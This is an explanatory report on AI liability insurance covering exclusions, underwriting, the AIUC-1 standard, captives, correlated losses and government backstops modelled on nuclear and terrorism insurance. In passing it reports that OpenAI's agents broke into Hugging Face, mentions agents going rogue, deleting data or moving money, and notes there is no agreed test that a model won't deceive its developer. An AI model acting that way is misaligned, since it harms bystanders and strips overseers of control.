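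Katsas relied on past refusals and an ongoing dispute as well as on Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into Claude, so the decision does not make every supplier's power to change its model a security risk. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and can change the next version, so an agency could probably make a similar case against any of them after a few inconvenient refusals. A developer can make that less likely by accepting every lawful use, but it would have to give up its own limits on those uses.

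Civilian agencies can also use Section 4713, and some of the AI model refusals they dislike may protect the public. For example, scientists at a disease-control agency have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but a filter against biological weapons may block their questions. The sensible solution is a separate version for vetted scientists, like the one Anthropic offered for national security work. After this ruling, an agency head could instead threaten to exclude the developer.

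Anthropic could afford to refuse. Amodei told employees that its app had risen to second place in the App Store, and the dispute did not stop its public share sale in November. A small contractor is less able to afford a refusal. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go well beyond the scope the government described to Lin in her section 3252 case.

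An agency that wanted stricter safety could also use the majority's reading. If a developer carelessly shipped a model with a hidden flaw, or protected its weights so badly that a thief could tamper with them, an agency head could exclude the developer without proving bad intent or waiting for an injury. Exclusion can also be quick, as Hegseth went from threat to designation in a week. But as with GSA's clause, other customers could keep using the model.

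## How insurers exclude, price and condition AI risk

Government purchasing terms bind only companies that sell to the government, but nearly every business buys liability insurance. An insurer can push a company to test its AI before anyone gets hurt, by charging more or refusing coverage if the company doesn't. So far, many large American insurers have instead prepared to stop covering AI losses, and only a few specialist policies depend on how well a company controls its AI.

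### Underwriting step by step

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops, and it wants liability insurance in case the agent makes an expensive mistake. A safety requirement can enter at every step:

1. Application: the insurer asks which model the agent uses, how much it can spend without approval and what has gone wrong before. False answers can cost the company its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to give up the policy.
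2. Risk assessment: the insurer estimates how often the agent will cause losses and how large they will be. It can rely on the application form, test the agent itself or ask for an outside audit.
3. Price: the premium has to cover the expected losses, the insurer's costs and a margin for error. A discount for outside testing gives the company a reason to pay for the tests.
4. Conditions: the insurer might require a person to approve any refund over $500, or prompt notice when the company changes the underlying model.
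5. Exclusions: the insurer removes kinds of loss that it doesn't want to cover. An exclusion that applies only to untested agents works as a safety rule.
6. Claim: the insurer investigates what happened and may refuse to pay if the company broke a condition, although some states allow this only if the breach contributed to the loss. It can then use what it learned to change the terms for similar customers.

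Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose monitoring the agent would cost $30,000 a year and reduce expected losses from $100,000 to $20,000. An uninsured company would pay for the monitoring, but a fully insured company with a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would keep the $80,000 saving. The insurer can fix this by cutting the premium by more than $30,000 for customers that monitor their agents, but only if it can check that they do.

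Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to want insurance most. Suppose half the applicants monitor their agents and have an expected loss of $20,000 each, while the other half don't and have an expected loss of $100,000 each. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least the average, $60,000. Careful companies may refuse to pay that much. If they leave, the insurer has only careless customers and must charge them at least $100,000.

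In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) looked for signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people who make decisions about corporate insurance. Companies that used generative AI heavily, or had suffered serious failures with it, wanted coverage more. This is only a hint, because adverse selection depends on differences that insurers can't see, and they can ask about heavy use and charge for it.

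### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine tests for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI in a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank.

| Test | What an insurer needs | The Geneva Association's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance at a rate it can identify | Hard to judge for systems that nobody has systematically validated |
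| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines and damage to reputation could make typical losses high |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | Customers who know little that it doesn't | Insurers struggle to verify how businesses manage their AI |
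| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Coverage that society accepts | Harmful or biased content may make some coverage unacceptable |
| Legality | Clear law that permits the coverage | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

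Jia and colleagues graded each test green, yellow or red, with red meaning that generative AI violates traditional standards of insurability. They say the problems stand out on the tests of maximum possible loss, average loss and information, but concede that the grades are subjective.

The finding on average loss may partly result from treating generative AI as a single risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples of losses ranging from C$812 to $1.5 billion. The smallest was Air Canada's, after its chatbot misinformed a customer, and the largest was Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors. In another case, criminals used a deepfake to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. An insurer would normally price bad advice, fraud and copyright claims separately,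 each of which has a narrower range of losses.

Information is the easiest of the three to improve. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, respondents reported that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI. Better application forms would solve only part of that problem, because a customer can change its model after filling in the form.

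### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most policies written before 2025 didn't mention AI, so they often covered losses from it by default. If a shop's chatbot defamed someone, the shop's general liability policy would probably cover the claim. Insurers call this silent coverage. It does nothing for safety, because an insurer that never thought about AI didn't ask about it or charge for the risk.

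A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent coverage. AIUC sells explicit coverage for agents, so it benefits if the figure alarms insurers and their customers.

Silent coverage can also fail when a customer needs it. CSIS notes that some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user", and that a policy defining a user as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent that goes rogue. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of suits over social-media addiction. The plaintiffs allege negligent design, as do the families suing OpenAI, so insurers might not have to defend AI companies under their older policies either.

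Insurers are now replacing this silence with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. Its first exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional forms:

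- CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the policy section on products and finished work.

For the CG 40 47 exclusion to apply, the loss only has to arise out of generative AI. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the claim.

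ISO's exclusion form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a camera system on a production line that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Insurers fear errors repeated at this scale, but it's unclear whether the form would exclude this one, because a court would have to decide whether a "pass" verdict is a response.

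W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI and claims about a customer's AI policies and procedures. A company with a careful safety programme therefore gets no more coverage than one without.

The word "alleged" matters because American insurers usually have to defend a customer if the allegations, true or false, would fall within the policy. Under Berkley's wording, a false allegation about AI could leave the customer paying its own lawyers. CSIS worries that any plaintiff's lawyer could strip a defendant of coverage by mentioning AI. But because the defendant's insurer often pays the settlement, most lawyers would have good reason to leave AI out of the complaint where they could. That would make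 it harder to learn how many injuries involve AI.

ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The existing definition already seems to cover most agents, because they run on models that generate text and code. A separate form might therefore let an insurer exclude agents while still covering chatbots, a narrower exclusion than many insurers have filed so far.

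### Exclusions filed and exclusions used

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. The Information found in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurers included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

Regulators appear to reject few of insurers' AI filings. Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected less than 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. The rest were presumably still pending. Regulators usually rejected filings because the wording was too broad, failed to define generative AI properly, removed the insurer's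 duty to defend or conflicted with state AI laws.

An approved exclusion affects nobody until an insurer puts it in a policy. The best count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, whose results Rosanes reports. Evidence about what happened next is much thinner:

| Stage | Evidence in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Insurers file an exclusion | 4,078 state-level records, in every state except Minnesota |
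| The form comes into force, so insurers may use it | 2,369 of those records |
| Insurers add it to customers' policies | No reliable count; a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them |
| A court decides what the exclusion means | No leading case |

AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it. Insurers file exclusions early so that the wording is ready if they need it, and they can then apply it only to the customers that worry them. They may also hesitate to use an exclusion because a business that depends on AI can switch to an insurer that still covers AI risk. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker with an interest in keeping coverage available, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,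 Marsh CEO Says*).

CSIS argues that losing coverage for an activity amounts to a ban on it for many businesses. That is probably too strong, since many small firms use computers without cyber insurance, but it is closer to the truth for suppliers whose customers require proof of coverage. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and predicted that a dedicated market would develop, as one did for cyber risk.

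A blanket exclusion removes moral hazard, because the company has to pay for its own mistakes. That gives a wealthy company a strong incentive to be careful. A small firm may be judgment-proof, and so can take the risk anyway and leave the people it injures unpaid. Neither firm gets guidance from its insurer on making its AI safer.

### Policies that do cover AI

Several insurers and insurance startups now cover AI explicitly. Their policies differ in what makes them pay and in how closely anyone examines the AI first:

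- Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. Its experts examine a model and agree a target error rate with the customer. If the model does worse than the target, the policy can pay for the customer's own losses without anyone having sued.
- Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. They cover legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when it gives false answers or breaks regulations. Armilla assesses the model before covering it.
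- AIUC covers AI agents for up to $50 million, but only if they pass an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.
- Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. It pays when someone brings a legal claim during the policy period. Testudo also compiles data on AI lawsuits, which helps it estimate how often each kind of business gets sued but says less about whether a particular system is safe.
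- CFC, a British specialist insurer, added explicit AI coverage to seven of its product lines in June 2026. This ends the uncertainty of silent coverage for its customers but does not by itself require any of them to test their AI.

Munich Re's approach links payment most directly to how the model behaves. It suits narrow tasks that can be tested on past cases. For example, Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool, and a lender can check that tool's answers against thousands of past applications. The approach would work much less well for rare disasters. If an agent did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem about 99% of the time.

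Cost also limits how much testing an insurer can demand. PYMNTS reports annual premiums ranging from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A $500 premium cannot pay for an audit by engineers, so a small business will usually get a questionnaire instead. Beazley, another insurer in the London market, already asks structured questions about how customers govern their AI and makes the answers a condition of coverage.

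Insurers also find it easier to cover a company that controls its own model. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for those that use services such as ChatGPT. A company that uses ChatGPT can't show an insurer how OpenAI trained the model or promise that OpenAI won't change it.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 is the clearest example of an insurer making safety requirements a condition of coverage. Its requirements for AI agents cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society requirements include safeguards against using an agent for cyberattacks or to help make weapons of mass destruction.

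To get a certificate, a company has to show an outside auditor that it has the required policies and controls, such as a plan for handling failures and a named person responsible for the agent. Outside testers also try to make the agent leak private data, invent facts, produce harmful content or use its tools in ways the company has forbidden. They repeat these tests every quarter.

The quarterly testing improves on an annual application form. If the company replaced the underlying model in April, the testers would examine the new version by the end of July at the latest. But they would examine it as part of a particular product. A customer-service agent could pass because its instructions and filters keep it on the subject of refunds, even if the underlying model had dangerous abilities that a thief or another customer could use.

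Several parties profit from AIUC-1. AIUC sells insurance to companies that meet the standard, auditors charge to check compliance, and certified companies can use the certificate to win customers. Schellman, whose chief executive asked who would audit the White House accord's auditors, is one of the accredited AIUC-1 auditors.

An insurer has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks, because it pays when a certified agent causes a loss. That reason is weaker if the company that writes the standard sells policies on behalf of other insurers, as Armilla does, and they bear most of the losses. The policy limit also caps what an insurer can lose. If the limit is $50 million, a $1 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $50 million one, so it has little financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster.

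No published study appears to show that AIUC-1 reduces incidents. It is probably too early for one, since ElevenLabs, an AI voice company and one of the few policyholders AIUC has named, became a policyholder only in February 2026. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would also mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

The same difficulty arises in judging Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security certificate. The government reports that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but some of that gap must come from the kind of organisation that applies. For AIUC-1, a better study would compare agents that narrowly passed the audit with agents that narrowly failed, or follow the same agents before and after certification. AIUC and its auditors have much of the data such a study would need.

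### Whether insurers make good regulators

People who want insurers to regulate AI usually cite fire and car insurance as precedents. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American towns now base their fire rules on model codes from private bodies like it. Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars. In 2011 the institute checked its own side-impact ratings against actual deaths and found that drivers of cars with the best rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with the worst.

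In both cases, insurers achieved much of this by paying for shared research and supporting public rules. A fire code binds a builder only after a government adopts it. When federal regulators dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulators had acted unlawfully. These examples are therefore less encouraging when legislatures are stalled.

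Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because insurers had to set their own requirements for software that changed quickly. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers had mostly failed as regulators. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked for shallow security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

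Competition explains much of this failure. An insurer that demands a thorough audit can lose the customer to a rival that asks only for a two-page form. CSIS accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's account but also says, inconsistently, that underwriters' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice.

After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, American cyber premiums more than doubled in a year, and many insurers began refusing customers that didn't use multi-factor authentication. By 2023 insurers were competing again and prices had started to fall. Insurers can evidently enforce a simple control once they have lost enough money, but waiting for losses is a poor way to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened before.

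CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked the tools to do better. They could not see inside their customers' systems, did not pool data on incidents and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. It proposes two remedies for AI:

- A national database of AI incidents, modelled on one that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details, and they get some protection from penalties in return. The government could start a voluntary version for AI without a new statute, but compulsory reporting of severe incidents would probably need one.
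- Licensed private verifiers that test AI systems against set standards. Connecticut will license up to five in a pilot that starts in July 2027, and a company that passes will be able to use the result as evidence in court.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper. Support for better data is broader. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents, and Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) argues that disclosure rules could let insurers price a wider range of risks.

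Data would help insurers set premiums, and verification would let them reward careful customers. Neither would stop an insurer from ignoring a bad test result to win a customer. Insurers have reduced that problem for buildings by using common ratings. The Insurance Services Office grades how well communities enforce their building codes, and many insurers use the grades to set prices.

ISO could do something similar with its AI exclusions. Insuraviews expects insurers to start making exceptions for AI use that a company discloses and lets others audit. If ISO wrote an exception for agents that pass a specified outside test, an insurer using the standard wording would have to change the policy to waive the test for a favoured customer. Insurers could still omit the exclusion, so the test would matter only if most of them included it.

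## Insurance for frontier developers and for catastrophic losses

Specialist policies for businesses that use AI provide at most about $50 million of cover. The companies that train the models face claims in the billions, and insurers have been unwilling to sell them that much cover. An AI catastrophe could cost far more. When the nuclear industry and city-centre landlords could not buy enough insurance against disasters, governments helped insure them, and several people want governments to do the same for AI.

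### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. One person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, the sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in the lawsuits it already faced. OpenAI may have bought more since. The states' settlement with Meta in August 2026 was worth up to 57 times the reported $300 million.

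Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could afford a catastrophe, and warned that insurers might lack the expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

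Anthropic's largest known legal bill came from a copyright lawsuit. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the company could lawfully train Claude on books but had infringed authors' rights by storing more than 7 million pirated copies. A trial could have brought damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

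Accounts differ on who paid. CSIS says Anthropic paid from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, says only that insurance didn't cover the full amount, which suggests insurers may have covered part of it. In May, Econofact found it unclear how much each had paid.

Anthropic could afford the settlement either way. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand, so the whole settlement would have used a little over 1% of it. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, so much of that cash might already have gone to data centres by the time victims of a catastrophe sought compensation.

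### Captives and contract caps

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can set up a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks. The company puts in capital, pays premiums and files claims with the captive. The captive can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against its largest losses. CSIS reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored the idea. OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

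A captive without reinsurance leaves the risk with the developer that owns it. If the captive holds $2 billion and the developer loses a $5 billion lawsuit, the captive pays $2 billion and the developer still owes $3 billion. The arrangement still helps victims, because the developer cannot easily spend the captive's reserves on chips.

Developers also pass losses to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a small firm pays $40,000 a year for a model and a flaw in the model costs it $5 million, the firm could recover at most $40,000. CSIS notes that even large customers accept such terms because they have only a few frontier developers to choose from.

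The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover customers sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, but not customers sued over a death, a defamatory answer or a cyberattack by an AI agent. Sellers reports that Anthropic discloses some uncapped indemnities in its prospectus.

These caps bind only the customer who signed the contract, so they would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by a bystander such as Hugging Face. Courts in many states also refuse to enforce them when the supplier was grossly negligent. Anthropic warned investors that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over its agents, which can run for days and may delete data or move money (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*).

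Where the caps hold, they put the cost on the wrong party, the customer. A customer can test its own product and limit what an agent may do, but only the developer can retrain the model.

### Safety pressure without an outside insurer

A self-insured developer still has good reason to prevent accidents whose damages it could pay. It has less reason to prevent larger ones, because it can't lose more than its assets (the judgment-proof problem). Self-insurance also means that no outsider with money at stake examines the company.

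Besides covering losses, insurers study a large client's culture and risk management before taking it on, provide services such as cybersecurity advice, and help it prove to customers that it is trustworthy, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. An insurer with several developers as clients could also apply what it learned from one to the others. Without this, a developer may not look for a problem until another developer discloses it. Anthropic reviewed its own tests for escapes only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

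The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to the most capable ones and those models already score near the top of public benchmarks. Insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk", in a phrase that CSIS quotes. To evaluate the models, they would need the kind of access that government testers get.

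Some pressure would remain without them:

- **Courts.** California does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay those itself even if it had full cover.
- **Other insurers.** A captive's reinsurers can ask questions, and so can the companies that insure directors against lawsuits. Sellers reports that Anthropic expects directors' cover to become more expensive.
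- **The board.** Anthropic says in its prospectus that a trust will generally elect most of its directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and to have expertise in fields including AI safety.

The trust comes closest to an outside inspector, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule it, and he considers it a body for good governance more than for safety. Its trustees also would not have to pay for an accident.

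### Why one flaw defeats pooling

Insurance works because most customers don't have losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $100 million a year, whether or not the losses tend to happen together. But the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically is from that average, is much larger if they do.

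If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is:

$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

If all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that hits everyone at once, it is:

$10 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $995 million

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | About $31 million | About $995 million |
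| What usually happens | Between 4 and 17 customers have a loss | Nothing, in 99 years out of 100 |
| Money the insurer needs | $200 million is enough in all but about one year in 600 | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium per customer, before expenses | About $108,000 | About $890,000 |

The premiums include an assumed 8% annual return to investors on the capital they put at risk. With independent losses, the insurer needs about $100 million of capital beyond the expected claims, which adds $8,000 to each premium. With a shared flaw, it needs about $9.9 billion, which adds roughly $790,000. Few businesses would pay $890,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10 million.

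Adding customers doesn't solve the problem. With 4,000 customers instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of independent losses would fall from 31% of the average cost to 16%. With a shared flaw, it would stay at almost ten times the average, and the insurer would need $40 billion to pay every claim. Real losses would be somewhere in between, since businesses use different models and a flaw rarely hurts all of them. But if the losses of any two customers had a correlation of only 5%, the standard deviation for 1,000 customers would be about $225 million.

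Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Contracts that cap the developer's liability increase the losses that insurers of ordinary businesses could face. If 1,000 customers each paid a developer $40,000 a year, liability was capped at one year's fees, and a flaw cost the customers $10 billion in total, the developer would owe them at most $40 million. The customers and their insurers would bear the rest.

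Conventional software has already caused losses of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. CSIS cites the outage as a model for AI losses, but also argues that each organisation's own systems limit cyber losses, which the outage contradicts. Insurers survived the outage partly because many policies pay only after several hours of disruption. They could limit their AI losses in similar ways, but their customers would then have less cover.

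### How governments back nuclear and terrorism insurance

In 1957 private insurers would offer American nuclear plants only $60 million of liability cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and capped what the industry could owe. Later amendments replaced the government money with a pool that every reactor operator in the country has to pay into if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

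Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Britain had set up a reinsurer that insurers own jointly, Pool Re, in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London led reinsurers to withdraw from the market.

| | Price-Anderson | TRIA | Pool Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The plant's private insurance, up to $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the kinds of insurance covered | Each insurer, up to a set amount |
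| Who pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $166 million per reactor, or $16 billion in all | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20% | Pool Re, from past premiums and its own reinsurance |
| What happens above that | Congress decides whether to provide more | Neither has to pay once losses pass $100 billion in a year | The Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs |
| What the government charges | Nothing, because it promises no fixed sum | Nothing in advance, but it can recover money later through a surcharge on policies | A share of Pool Re's premiums |
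| Safety conditions | A federal licence and constant inspection | None | Pool Re has offered discounts to businesses that improve their security |

Price-Anderson does the most for safety, although much of that comes from the licensing system around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every plant, and private nuclear insurers also send engineers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded an institute to grade one another's plants, and their mutual insurer considers the institute's grades when setting premiums. Operators had a financial reason to care about safety at other plants because each would have to help pay for an accident at any of them.

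The private layer of nuclear insurance is also small. Insurers have $500 million at stake when they inspect nuclear plants, not much more than OpenAI's reported cover. So an insurer can have reason to inspect even if it couldn't pay for the worst case.

TRIA gives the government far less influence over safety. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but a landlord doesn't have to protect a building in any particular way to get it. That may be reasonable because landlords can do little to prevent terrorism, but it would be a poor model for AI developers, who decide how to train and contain the systems that could cause the loss.

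### How AI differs

The United States has fewer than a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. CSIS contrasts them with the millions of business processes that now use AI, which no single agency oversees. The contrast is weaker for developers, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a government insured those companies and left their customers to the ordinary insurance market, it would have fewer companies to inspect than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has plants. Its inspections would still not cover models that thieves had copied or developers had published.

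Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. Engineers broadly agree on how to cool a reactor, but there is no similar agreement on how to show that a model won't deceive its developer. Inspectors could still check simpler things, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet.

Harm from AI can be harder to trace to its cause than harm from a nuclear accident, and this is the hardest difference between them to deal with. Instruments can find where radiation comes from. OpenAI had its own agents' records, but it didn't acknowledge that they were behind the attack on Hugging Face until five days after Hugging Face announced it. If a criminal used an unknown model to make a pathogen, investigators might never identify the developer. Under Price-Anderson, a nuclear operator gives up most of its defences after an accident that regulators classify as extraordinary. Victims then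 don't have to prove negligence, but they still have to show that the radiation injured them.

A backstop would also need someone to decide whether an event qualified. Under TRIA, the Treasury Secretary has to certify an act of terrorism before the government pays. No secretary certified one in the programme's first two decades, which included the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Deciding whether a wave of thefts came from one flawed coding model would be harder than certifying an act of terrorism.

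The possible losses are larger, too. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord formed a pool like the nuclear one, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion to match that pool's $16 billion, or about $167 billion to cover a $1 trillion catastrophe.

### Proposals for compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. According to CSIS, he expects scrutiny from insurers to force developers to invest in safety. Under such a requirement, a developer could not avoid that scrutiny by insuring itself.

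Governments would find it difficult to decide how much cover to require. Requiring $10 billion would amount to a ban if a company could buy only $300 million, but under a $300 million requirement the insurer would lose no more in a catastrophe than in a moderately bad accident. A government could start with what the market offers and raise the requirement as insurers gained experience, much as the private layer of insurance for nuclear plants rose from $60 million to $500 million.

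In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making AI developers strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer, the cloud company or the customer. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance up to the cap. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as they have with nuclear power.

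In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure losses above the limit and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. In the earlier example, a $100 billion developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The government would cover the $900 billion that the developer could not pay, for a fee of $900 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $450 million in fees and $50 million in its own expected losses. This $500 million equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer would take the precaution if it cost $200 million, which it would not do under ordinary liability.

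The fee has an important advantage over punitive damages for near misses because the developer pays before anything has gone wrong. It would work even for the risk of extinction. But the fee, like those damages, is only as accurate as the estimate behind the 0.1% figure.

Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect the others to be honest. That condition is doubtful when many of the experts work for companies that want low fees. The method also can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them share.

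CSIS is more cautious. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but phase it in, and says better data on AI incidents must come first. It calls the backstop "Price-Anderson-style" in one place and "TRIA-style" in another, but the two would affect developers very differently. Under Price-Anderson, the nuclear model, developers would pay for one another's accidents. Under TRIA, the terrorism model, taxpayers would pay most of a large loss and recover some of it later.

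### Whether a backstop would subsidise risk

Critics argue that a government backstop would lead developers to take more risks, but that depends on which losses it covers. The $100 billion developer never expected to pay the last $900 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the government pays that part, taxpayers bear losses that victims would otherwise have borne, and the developer's expected loss stays at $100 million a year. But if Congress also capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, its expected loss would fall to $16 million a year, and it would have much less reason to be careful.

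The usual reply is that the government can demand premiums and inspections in return for cover. The nuclear system shows that inspections are possible, and Trout's fee shows how premiums could give developers the right incentive. A government insurer could also refuse to cover a model that failed inspection. If the law made cover compulsory, refusal would stop the developer from using the model, so the insurer would in effect be issuing licences.

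However, governments often charge too little for insurance. The US flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for decades, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt. AI developers are fewer and richer than homeowners, and they can argue that high premiums would help China. China is already using insurance to speed up adoption. In March 2026 its government issued guidelines that call for specialised AI insurance and a national system of risk reserves, according to CSIS. A backstop that Congress designed mainly to keep pace with China would probably have weak safety conditions.

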